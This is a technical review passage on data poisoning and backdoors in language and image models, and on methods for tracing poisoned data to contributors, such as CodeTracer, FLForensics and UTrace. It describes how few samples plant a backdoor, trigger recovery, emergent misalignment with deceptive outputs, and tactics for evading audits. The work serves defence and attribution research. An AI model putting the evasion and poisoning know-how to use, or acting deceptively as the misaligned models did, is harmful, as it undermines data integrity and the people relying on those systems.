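A poisoned share of 5% makes tracing easier than it would be in a large training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionately more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

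For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and again success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In one of their tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The number needed also depends on which examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and saw success rates from 3% to 80% with different choices of examples.

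When the number of poisoned documents stays constant, false accusations become more likely as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the rest of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text consisted of documents of that length, it would contain about 155 million clean documents. A tracing method that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would return about 15,500 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

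Suppose that one contributor supplied 30% of those documents, all clean, and another supplied 1%, including all the poison. The innocent contributor would have about 4,650 flagged documents and the guilty one about 400, so counting flags would point to the wrong party. Dividing by the size of each contribution would correct this, since the guilty contributor's rate would be about two and a half times the other's. If the poison had come from the large contributor instead, that contributor's rate would have risen by only about 5%, which ordinary differences between contributors' data could easily hide.

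The finding also helps investigators a little, because they search for the poisoned examples, and the number needed to plant a backdoor does not fall as models grow.

### Attributing backdoored code completions

Code-completion models suggest the next lines of a program as a programmer types. An attacker can plant files in public code collections so that a model fine-tuned on them suggests insecure code in certain contexts. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which traces such suggestions. It assumes that the company running the model kept the training files but not the gradients, which take up too much space.

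CodeTracer starts from the programmer's prompt and the bad suggestion. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, writes a structured description of the flaw, which Gao and colleagues call a fingerprint. It includes what makes the code unsafe and how the flaw might be disguised. A second program converts the insecure snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that are similar for similar code, then selects the 500 files with the closest matches. The language model then checks whether each of these files has the unsafe behaviour described in the fingerprint.

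The training set held 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. Across eight published attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average. Shan and colleagues' clustering and unlearning method, which had worked well on images, missed 17% to 89%. Tracing one suggestion with CodeTracer took under a minute and cost about 33 cents. Gao and colleagues report that CodeTracer still worked with eight million clean files, where the poisoned share was about as small as in the pretraining experiments. They report that it also worked against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised their files.

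In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. The paper rounds this false positive rate to 0.00, but there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Such errors are probably hard to avoid, because the language model judges whether a file contains the same flaw, and honest programmers write insecure code too. Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, which is good evidence that they included the cause. It does not show which of them were responsible, and a contributor whose files were flagged might have supplied only harmless ones. The shortlist limits false flags to 500, however large the dataset.

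CodeTracer also needs more access to the training data than a confidential consortium normally allows, because one program processes the entire training set and a language model reads the shortlisted files. A fabricated incident report can mislead both CodeTracer and Shan and colleagues' method.

### When the cause looks nothing like the behaviour

CodeTracer works because insecure suggestions come from insecure files. But in emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, the behaviour and its cause look unrelated. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, so searching the training data for malicious advice would find nothing.

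Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradients to look for the connection between training examples and harmful responses. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, leaves out the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the network. It compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, then scores a training example by how well its gradient agrees with the gradients of the harmful responses. They applied it to already misaligned models, using 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

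In a model from the Mistral family, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, when guessing would give 50%. A signal as weak as Qwen's is almost useless for judging a single example. Over thousands of examples from one contributor, it could produce a clear difference in average scores, but that comparison would need a fair baseline. Reddy and colleagues had matched secure code to compare with, but hospitals differ in their patients, doctors and note-taking, and any of these could shift a hospital's average score.

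Reddy and colleagues also applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, to find out why ordinary fine-tuning can make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Processing the dataset took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of a collection of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of one standard attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model instead chose the 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rates hardly changed.

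The removed examples included failed program runs and arithmetic told as a story, although Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such features cause the harm. The result is useful for cleaning a dataset but would be a poor basis for blaming a contributor. Deleting almost 188,000 examples eliminated at most about a fifth of the successful attacks. Nobody had planted any of these examples, and if they had come from ten contributors, probably all ten would have lost some.

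In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour from training data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. An arbiter who read every sequence would see only numbers, and so could not clear a contributor just because their data looked harmless. A content-based method like CodeTracer would also have nothing to match.

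Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An investigator who replayed an incident without the original system prompt could therefore conclude that nothing was wrong. The paper's title is broader than its evidence, because Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

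The number sequences leave a statistical trace. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the trait passes through the digits that teacher and student would have predicted differently. The effect vanished when training ignored those digits. An investigator with both models could look for them, but a consortium would rarely have the teacher.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

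RepT, CodeTracer and SimpleLoRIF all start from an example of the bad behaviour. A hospital that only suspects a backdoor, perhaps after a tip from a former employee, must first find an input that triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with one to 70 billion parameters, to test how well an investigator can find such inputs. The investigator has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

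In the simplest method, which worked best, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list of candidates. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but testing every two-token phrase would be much harder, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million of them.

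Methods that construct a trigger step by step, using gradients to choose better tokens, need no such list, but they never recovered the planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Jailbreaks also interfered with the token search. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens reversed the answer, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how strongly each string disrupted the link between the input and the parameters behind the target behaviour, because real triggers disrupted that link much more.

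Some backdoors are triggered by a concept instead of a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when prompts referred to Joe Biden in various ways, and it also misbehaved for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. An investigator who discovered the Trump trigger and searched the training data for "Trump" would find only harmless documents, and might suspect whoever supplied them.

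A whole task can also be the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert the attacker's chosen content whenever they perform one particular task, such as writing a verse. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task but never in the original's. It found "Guatemala" in 87% of one poisoned model's verses.

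The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the others hardly showed the planted behaviour. Among the 53 models that produced it at least 60% of the time, the method identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. A verse about Guatemala could then serve as the incident input for RepT. The method needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

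## Identifying malicious clients in federated learning

RepT and CodeTracer compare an incident with the training examples. In federated learning, the operator has only the updates from each client, here a hospital, so it can at most work out which hospital's updates caused the model's mistake. There is then no need to trace suspicious scans to the hospital that supplied them, and the approach also covers a hospital that tampered with its updates without having any poisoned scans.

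*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, proposes FLForensics. Jia and colleagues call it the first method for finding malicious clients after a poisoned model has been deployed. FLForensics needs each client's individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

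### Scoring each client's updates

During training, the server saves the current model and every client's update in some of the rounds. After an incident, the calculation starts from the loss L on the incident input x, with the wrong answer, "benign", treated as correct. Successful poisoning lowers this loss as training proceeds. Taylor's formula approximates a smooth function over a short distance by a straight line, so the change in one round is about

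L(wₜ₊₁) − L(wₜ) ≈ gₜ(x)ᵀ (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the list of parameters at the start of round t and gₜ(x) is the gradient of L at that point. The parameters changed because the server combined the clients' updates, so it can credit each client with a part of the change. Adding up those parts over the saved rounds gives client i's responsibility score:

sᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ · gₜ(x)ᵀ uₜ,ᵢ

Here uₜ,ᵢ is the client's update in round t and αₜ is the server's learning rate. The minus sign makes the score positive for a client whose updates lowered the loss and so pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The formula is the same as TracIn's, except that it uses a hospital's whole update instead of one scan's gradient. It treats each update as if the server had applied it alone. With plain averaging, this simplification only multiplies every score by the same factor. Jia and colleagues also rescaled every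 update to length one in their experiments, so a client could not change its score by sending a longer or shorter update.

### Honest clients with many examples of the target label

Suppose Hospital 3 runs a screening programme and almost all its scans are benign. Its updates push the model towards "benign" on nearly any image, including the one in the incident. Hospital 3 may therefore score as high as Hospital 7, which planted the grey square. Jia and colleagues call the label the attacker wants the "target label". An honest client with many examples of that label, such as Hospital 3, can be called "label-rich".

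To tell the two hospitals apart, the server repeats the calculation with a second, ordinary input x′. This can be random noise, which the server also labels "benign":

s′ᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ · gₜ(x′)ᵀ uₜ,ᵢ

Hospital 3's updates make "benign" more likely for the noise as well, so both its scores are high. Hospital 7's updates do this mainly when the square is present, so its second score should be low. The other hospitals should have low scores on both inputs.

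FLForensics then groups clients whose pairs of scores are close together, using a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups in advance. It first rescales the two scores so that both count equally. It sets aside any cluster whose average sᵢ is not positive, and for each remaining cluster C it calculates

r(C) = Σ s′ᵢ / Σ sᵢ

with both sums running over the clients in C. The threshold is the same ratio calculated over all the remaining clusters together. FLForensics flags every cluster whose ratio is at or below the threshold, and it applies the same test individually to clients that fit in no cluster.

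For example, suppose a consortium of 100 clinics has 20 malicious members with scores of (8, 2), ten label-rich members with (6, 9) and 70 others with (−1, −1). FLForensics drops the 70 others from consideration because their first score is negative. The ratio of the second score to the first is 2/8 = 0.25 for the malicious clinics and 9/6 = 1.5 for the label-rich ones. The threshold is (20 × 2 + 10 × 9) / (20 × 8 + 10 × 6), or about 0.59, so FLForensics flags the 20 malicious clinics and clears the ten label-rich ones.

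Jia and colleagues measured how much the second input matters by leaving it out. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and gave each group of ten clients half the images in one class. Each client in the target label's group therefore had about 250 images with that label, while each client in the other groups had about 28. Without the second input, the method found all 20 malicious clients but also flagged ten of the 80 honest ones (12.5%). It flagged no honest clients under the same attack when the input was included.

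Label-rich clients also cause errors in methods that have access to the data. Jia and colleagues gave Shan and colleagues' clustering and unlearning method full access to the clients' images, and it too flagged 12.5% of the honest clients. They then trained a single model on pooled, unbalanced data in which the target label was common. Shan and colleagues' method flagged 18.9% of the clean images, compared with 0.8% for FLForensics. The very low error rates that Shan and colleagues reported may therefore not hold for medical data, in which one diagnosis usually far outnumbers another.

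Whether a label-rich client counts as a false positive depends on what "responsible" means. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) defines the clients most responsible for a prediction as those whose training data contain the predicted label. Its method finds the neurons that mattered most for the prediction, measures how much each client's version of those neurons contributed, and ranks the clients. In the paper's example, ten hospitals train a classifier of colon tissue, and the method credits the prediction "mucus" to the hospital with mucus images. Gill and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99% across 30 settings. Their definition suits a consortium that wants to reward useful contributors, but in an investigation of the grey square it would count Hospital 3 as a correct answer.

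### Results for FLForensics

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks, using four image datasets and one collection of tweets. In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. In the Scaling attack, a malicious client adds a trigger to copies of its own examples and changes their labels. It can also multiply its update to give it more weight, but Jia and colleagues did not do this by default. In the "a little is enough" (ALIE) attack, the client also calculates an update designed to pass for an honest one. The Edge attack uses unusual examples without a trigger, such as unripe bananas labelled "cucumber".

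FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly in the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, and made no errors in 11 of them. At worst, it flagged three of 80 honest clients, and in another test it missed one of eight malicious ones. In a separate test with clean-label poisoning on CIFAR-10, it found all the malicious clients but also flagged five of 80 honest ones.

These figures rest on very few incidents. Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified input at random for each dataset, whereas Shan and colleagues had used 1,000 for each combination. Errors also tend to come in groups, because label-rich clients have similar scores and land in the same cluster. Testing a different incident could therefore produce ten wrongful accusations instead of none.

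The ten hospitals would also be a much smaller group than any in these tests, which had at least 40 clients and at least eight attackers. Jia and colleagues set the clustering algorithm to form no cluster smaller than seven, so a single dishonest hospital could never form its own. If no other cluster had a positive average score, there would be no threshold to test that hospital against. For the dataset with 40 clients, Jia and colleagues worked around the minimum by entering every client's scores twice. That fix would need testing to show how well it worked for ten hospitals.

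Storage is a smaller obstacle. For CIFAR-10, the server saved every tenth of 1,500 rounds, which took 15.22 gigabytes for 100 clients, or roughly one megabyte per update. The method also gave a perfect result with 50 saved rounds, but with ten it flagged three honest clients. Storage grows in proportion to the size of the model, the number of saved rounds and the number of clients. If the hospitals' model had 25 million parameters at four bytes each, 150 rounds from ten hospitals would take about 150 gigabytes. Updates can reveal scans, and Jia and colleagues concede that storing updates adds a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

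### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues also prove that malicious clients score at least as high on the incident as honest clients that have few examples of the target label, and that the gap s′ᵢ − sᵢ is no larger for a malicious client than for any honest one. The proofs assume that every client takes part in every saved round, that the second input is a real example of the target label, and that the loss changes linearly over each update. They also assume that, in each of these rounds, every malicious client's update makes the wrong answer on the incident at least as likely as any honest client's update does, and that the reverse holds for the second input.

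This last assumption nearly states the conclusion. If the loss changes linearly, ranking clients by the loss after their updates is the same as ranking them by their contribution to the score, and the proof only has to add up the rounds. The theorems therefore describe the attacks for which the scores work, but they don't show that real attacks are like this. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice, and their main experiments used random noise instead of a real second input.

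The ratio test can also fail if the honest client's second score is negative. If a malicious client had scores of (10, −1) and an honest one had (1, −0.9), the malicious client would have the smaller gap, as the theorem requires. But its ratio would be −0.1 and the honest client's −0.9, so the honest client would look more suspicious. A label-rich client would normally have a positive second score, but this is not guaranteed when the second input is noise.

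### Attacks that partly escape

Jia and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide the malicious clients without making the attack ineffective. They tested this by varying the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10, again with 20 malicious and 80 honest clients. The table converts some of their rates into numbers of clients.

| Variation | Success rate of the attack | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
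|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Each client attacks in half of the rounds, at random | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Each client attacks in a fifth of the rounds, at random | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Attack in every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| Trigger in a random place | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

The claim holds for complete escape, since every malicious client went undetected only in attacks that had practically failed. It doesn't hold for individual attackers. Two of the 20 escaped when the backdoor worked more than half the time, and seven escaped when it worked one time in five. A diagnostic model that called every fifth marked tumour benign would still be dangerous. Finding 13 of the 20 attackers would expose the attack but leave the other seven in the consortium.

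Jia and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows which rounds the server saves. If the server always saved every tenth round, a malicious client could send honest updates in those rounds and poisoned ones in the other nine. The backdoor would probably survive, but the saved rounds would look clean. The server could make this harder by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret until training ends.

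The last row of the table shows a different problem. The trigger had almost no effect, so the misclassified input was probably an ordinary mistake, yet FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and no malicious ones. This happens because its threshold is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, and at least one of those ratios is always at or below the average. FLForensics must therefore flag at least one client whenever some cluster has a positive average score, even if every client is honest.

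To guard against this, Jia and colleagues added a preliminary check. If every cluster with a positive average has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the incident looks much like the ordinary input, and the server treats it as an ordinary mistake. The check correctly classified 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. At that rate, two of every 100 ordinary errors would lead to an investigation that was bound to blame someone, so a hospital network that traced every misdiagnosis would soon accumulate wrongful accusations. FLForensics also fails against attacks that lower accuracy in general, because these attacks have no special input that differs from an ordinary one.

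### Detecting attackers during training

An older approach is to catch malicious clients before the model is deployed. FLDetector (2022) predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't match the prediction. It assumes that honest clients follow the agreed training procedure and attackers invent their updates. But a client can follow the procedure while training on poisoned data, so Jia and colleagues argue that FLDetector cannot detect data poisoning.

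In their tests, FLDetector classified 96% of clients correctly under the Scaling attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only 40% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on the tweets. Against ALIE, it flagged every honest client and cleared every malicious one on three of the five datasets, probably because the attackers' calculated updates were more regular from round to round than the honest clients' real ones.

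*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also looks for changes in each client's behaviour over time, but combines this with other evidence. It examines the signs and relative sizes of the numbers in each update, along with the parts of the network that extract features and assign labels. For backdoors, it first looks for clients whose features differ from those of the other clients in the same round. It then uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting the next state of a changing system, to forecast how each client's features should develop. A client whose features depart abruptly from the forecast becomes a suspect. This second check avoids wrongly flagging a hospital whose data have always been unusual, because its updates differ from other clients' updates but not from its own earlier ones.

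Across 24 combinations of backdoor attack, dataset and model, FLTracer had an average true positive rate of 99.13% and a false positive rate of 2.29%. It also estimates when an attack began and what type it was, and it correctly identified the type for 80% of backdoor attacks. It can be used before any incident has occurred, and it removes suspicious updates before they can affect the model.

However, FLTracer's rates apply to single rounds, and a client flagged in one round can take part in the next. If the errors were independent, an honest hospital that took part in 50 rounds would have about a 69% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice, the same few unusual hospitals are probably falsely flagged repeatedly. Either way, it is reasonable to leave out an update because of one flag, but one flag is weak evidence for accusing the hospital that sent it.

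Zhang and colleagues assume that honest clients' data stay the same or change slowly, and they accept that FLTracer will exclude an honest client whose data change suddenly. A hospital's data could change this way after it buys a new scanner. In the main tests, the attackers behaved honestly for many rounds before attacking, which gave the forecast a change to detect. When attackers started in the first round, FLTracer could rely only on the comparison between clients, and the attack succeeded 14% of the time. Another attacker, who knew all the honest updates and withheld the most conspicuous changes, reached a 27% success rate after 100 rounds.

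A consortium could use both FLTracer and FLForensics, since they suit different stages of the same case. If FLTracer misses an attack, the consortium could still run FLForensics, provided the server had saved the updates it needs. Both methods rely on an honest server, since a dishonest operator could alter the stored updates to incriminate a hospital.

### Later methods and tests

The reported accuracy of FLForensics comes from its own developers. Several later methods return to detecting malicious clients during training. *MARS* (Wan et al., 2025) clusters the clients' models by how strongly they show signs of a backdoor. *FLARE* (2025) gives each client a reputation that carries over between rounds, to catch clients that alternate between good and bad behaviour. *FLAegis* (2025) flags clients by the similarity of their updates, then combines the remaining updates so as to limit the harm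 from any attackers it missed.

*PoCQ* (2026) shows that detection can wrongly flag most honest participants. It compares three systems for federated learning without a central server, on data that differ between participants. Averaged over five attacks, one of them, LBFL, caught 57.6% of the attackers but flagged 76.5% of the honest participants. When nobody attacked, it flagged 80.8% of them. The PoCQ system flagged 1.1% of the honest participants but caught only 39.3% of the attackers, and it caught none that used the "a little is enough" attack.

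A defence can also stop an attack without identifying the attackers. FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server calculates from its own small, clean dataset, and gives more weight to updates that point the same way. In Jia and colleagues' tests against FLTrust, the Scaling and ALIE attacks succeeded at least 64% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of the time on MNIST. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust with ten clients and found that attacks almost never succeeded until all ten were malicious. Yet every client received a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, but an operator who didn't already know which clients were malicious would not have known what score separated the two groups.

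## Scoring contributors under secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), a few servers train the model on shares of the hospitals' scans. The contributors never send updates, so FLForensics would have nothing to compare. But together the servers hold all the scans, the labels and the model, which is more than the server in federated learning has. They can run almost any tracing method on the shares and reveal only the final result. The obstacle is communication, because servers can add shares on their own but have to exchange messages whenever they multiply them.

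Some methods also can't use their usual shortcuts under MPC. Shan and colleagues' search drops scans once it has cleared them, but here that would reveal which scans it had cleared. Rose and colleagues point out that every round would therefore have to cover the whole dataset.

### Naming contributors instead of examples

A list of suspicious scans would leak private data. Suppose someone has a copy of a patient's scan and wants to know whether it was in the training set, which would show that one of the hospitals had treated the patient. They report the scan as an incident. If the scan was in the training set with the label that the model now gives it, its gradient is identical to the incident's at every checkpoint, so the cosine between them is exactly 1. Few other scans would come close, so the person could tell from the scores whether the scan was in the training set. This is a membership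 inference attack, the risk that Rose and colleagues want to avoid.

Under MPC, the servers can calculate a score for each scan, keep the scores in shares and open only one number per hospital. This reveals less, but if that number were the hospital's highest score, the same trick would still show which hospital had treated the patient. The average of the 32 highest scores would reveal much less. If the other 31 were about 0.2, the matching scan would raise the average only from 0.20 to about 0.23.

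*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a framework for auditing models trained under MPC. Arc has one audit that scores individual examples and another that scores contributors, and the paper too notes that contributor scores reveal less.

### The unlearning audit

Arc audits contributors by removing one contributor's data at a time and checking whether the error goes away. The method, which Rose and colleagues call Camel, comes from an earlier workshop paper, *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022). Retraining the hospitals' model without each member in turn would take ten full training runs, so the audit uses approximate unlearning instead, much as Shan and colleagues do. For each hospital, the servers start from the finished model and train it a little further so that it gives every label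 the same probability on that hospital's scans. This produces ten altered models. After an incident, the servers run the scan through all ten. If the answer "benign" becomes much less likely only in the model that has unlearned Hospital 7's data, Hospital 7 is the suspect.

Rose and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this audit, in which the model exactly reproduces the label frequencies in its training data and the trigger never occurs in clean data. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer on the incident, C the number of labels, and q the share of all the poison that the contributor supplied. Unlearning an innocent contributor leaves p as it was. Unlearning a guilty one changes it to

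p′ = p − q (p − 1/C)

With two labels, a single guilty hospital and p = 0.99, unlearning lowers the probability to 0.50 and raises the loss on the wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.69, which is easy to notice. But Hospital 7 could label only 55% of its marked scans "benign" and the rest correctly. Then p would be 0.55, so the model would still answer "benign", but unlearning would raise the loss only from 0.60 to 0.69. The audit is also weaker when several contributors share the poison, because q is then small.

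Rose and colleagues demonstrated this weakness by adding heavy label noise to a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 by one contributor among ten. The unlearning audit identified the guilty contributor 22% of the time, down from 100% without the noise. They also built a backdoor that turns each class into a different one, so it works only if the model still recognises the original class. Unlearning an innocent contributor's data can damage that ability and so weaken the backdoor, which makes the contributor look guilty. When they combined the two methods, the audit identified the guilty contributor in fewer than 1% of cases. Its ranking was hardly better than random. The average of one divided by the guilty contributor's rank was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for a random ordering of ten contributors.

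### How UTrace works

UTrace leaves the model alone and compares gradients. It adapts GAS, the method of Hammoudeh and Lowd that scores training examples by the cosine between their gradients and the incident's. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the procedure is:

1. At each of 50 checkpoints spread evenly over training, the servers compute a gradient for every training example, using only the last layer of the network.
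2. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 64 numbers, and store the result in shares.
3. After an incident, they compute the incident's gradient at every checkpoint and compress it with the same matrices.
4. For each training example, they take the cosine between its compressed gradient and the incident's at each checkpoint, multiply it by the learning rate and add up the results.
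5. For each contributor, they average the 32 highest of these scores.
6. They rank the contributors by this average and accuse any whose average exceeds a threshold.

If Gₜ is the random matrix for checkpoint t, the influence score of example z for incident x is

c(z, x) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos( Gₜ gₜ(z), Gₜ gₜ(x) )

and the responsibility score of contributor i is

sᵢ = (1/k) Σ c(z, x)

where the second sum runs over the k examples of contributor i with the highest influence scores.

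Such random matrices preserve inner products on average, but any one of them can distort a particular angle. Rose and colleagues therefore draw a new matrix for each checkpoint, so a bad matrix distorts only one term of the sum. For 50,000 images and 50 checkpoints, the compressed gradients contain 160 million numbers, which take up about 640 megabytes at four bytes each before the servers split them into shares. Full gradients of the same network, with its roughly 11 million parameters, would take up about 110 terabytes. Because the servers keep the compressed gradients, the hospitals do not have to supply their scans again after an incident, whereas an audit in Arc would require them to.

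Using only the last layer also makes the score easier to interpret. That layer converts a list of features, which the earlier layers have extracted from the image, into a number for each label. Its gradient depends on the features and on the error, meaning the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Apart from the effect of compression,

cosine of gradients = cosine of errors × cosine of features

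With only two labels, the errors of two examples point in the same direction if their labels agree and in opposite directions if they don't. The hospitals' version of UTrace would therefore give a high score to any scan that is labelled "benign" and has features like those of the incident. A malignant scan with a grey square and a false "benign" label closely fits this description.

The score weights each checkpoint by the learning rate at that point in training. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the learning rate fell tenfold after a third of the training and tenfold again after two thirds, so the checkpoints from the first third carried about 90% of the weight. A backdoor that the model learned late in training would therefore barely affect the score. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spaced checkpoints may be a poor choice for behaviour the model learns very late or very quickly, but nobody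 knows during training which checkpoints will matter.

### Why only the highest scores count

Averaging the scores of all a hospital's scans would hide a few poisoned ones. Suppose Hospital 7 supplied 5,000 scans, of which five are poisoned and score 0.9 each. The others average 0, and the highest of them score near 0.2. The hospital's mean score is then 5 × 0.9 / 5,000, or about 0.001, and chance differences between honest hospitals could easily exceed that.

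If the servers average only the 32 highest scores, Hospital 7 gets

(5 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.2) / 32 ≈ 0.31

while an honest hospital whose 32 highest scores are all near 0.2 gets 0.20.

A smaller k would widen the gap. With k = 5, Hospital 7 would score 0.9. But a small k also gives more weight to coincidences. If one innocent scan at another hospital scored 0.9, that hospital would also score 0.9 with k = 1, but only about 0.22 with k = 32. In the tests on CIFAR-10, values below 16 weakened the method, and with very large values the clean examples outweighed the poisoned ones. The best k varied with the attack, which an investigator does not know in advance.

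The published tests used far more poison than five examples in 5,000. Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors, about 5,000 images each, and a lone attacker had between 500 and 2,500 poisoned images, far more than k. The five-in-5,000 case gives a reason to expect that averaging the highest scores helps with heavily diluted poison, but the single-attacker experiments do not confirm this.

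### Computing the scores on shares

The cosine of two gradients requires a division and two square roots, which are slow under MPC because they take many rounds of messages. Rose and colleagues instead multiply the gradients' squared lengths together and compute one reciprocal square root.

Finding the 32 highest scores is also awkward, because the servers must not learn which scans they belong to. An ordinary program would reveal this by comparing scores and keeping the larger ones. The servers instead sort all of a contributor's scores in a way that looks the same whatever the scores are, then take the top 32.

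To save more time, the servers can first pick, for each contributor, the 512 examples with the largest plain inner products, as in TracIn, and compute cosines only for those. This brings back the low-loss penalty that GAS was designed to remove, so a well-learned poisoned example may be left out of the 512 even if its cosine would have been the highest. The shortcut failed in this way on a collection of film reviews, where it did not select the relevant poisoned examples and Rose and colleagues had to compute every cosine. It worked for BadNets on images, where the attacker had 2,500 poisoned examples, but the risk of missing them all would be much greater if the attacker had only five.

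### Results with one malicious contributor

To set the threshold, Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data and chose a cutoff at which 0.1% of contributors would be accused when such a model made an ordinary mistake. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets and the subpopulation attack used false labels. Witches' Brew slightly changes correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies a particular test image. Sleeper Agent uses a similar technique to plant a backdoor. The table gives the results for one malicious contributor among ten.

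| Attack | Poisoned images | Guilty contributor accused: UTrace | Guilty contributor accused: unlearning audit | Innocent contributors accused: UTrace | Innocent contributors accused: unlearning audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.02% | 2.47% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72% | 92% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35% | 79% | 0.10% | 0% |

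UTrace is very reliable for BadNets, the easiest of these attacks to trace, but much less reliable for the others. It seldom flagged an innocent contributor, so when it failed, it usually flagged nobody. The unlearning audit's 2.47% false-positive rate applies to each of nine innocent contributors, so if the errors were independent, the audit would flag at least one of them in about 20% of incidents. Rose and colleagues explain that a reliable threshold is hard to set because the loss on a well-learned backdoor is close to zero and can vary by orders of magnitude when the servers unlearn innocent data.

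According to the paper's summary, UTrace did better than unlearning on every attack except Sleeper Agent. But for a lone attacker, unlearning was also better at tracing the subpopulation attack, both in the table and in its rankings. In tests on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, unlearning ranked the contributors perfectly for every attack, and UTrace did not. UTrace's main advantages are that it resists attacks that exploit unlearning and, in most of the tests, performs better when several contributors share the poison. For example, against one contributor using the noisy version of BadNets, which Rose and colleagues designed to defeat unlearning, UTrace had a true positive rate of 99.5%, compared with 22% for the unlearning audit. But they left attacks designed to defeat UTrace for future work.

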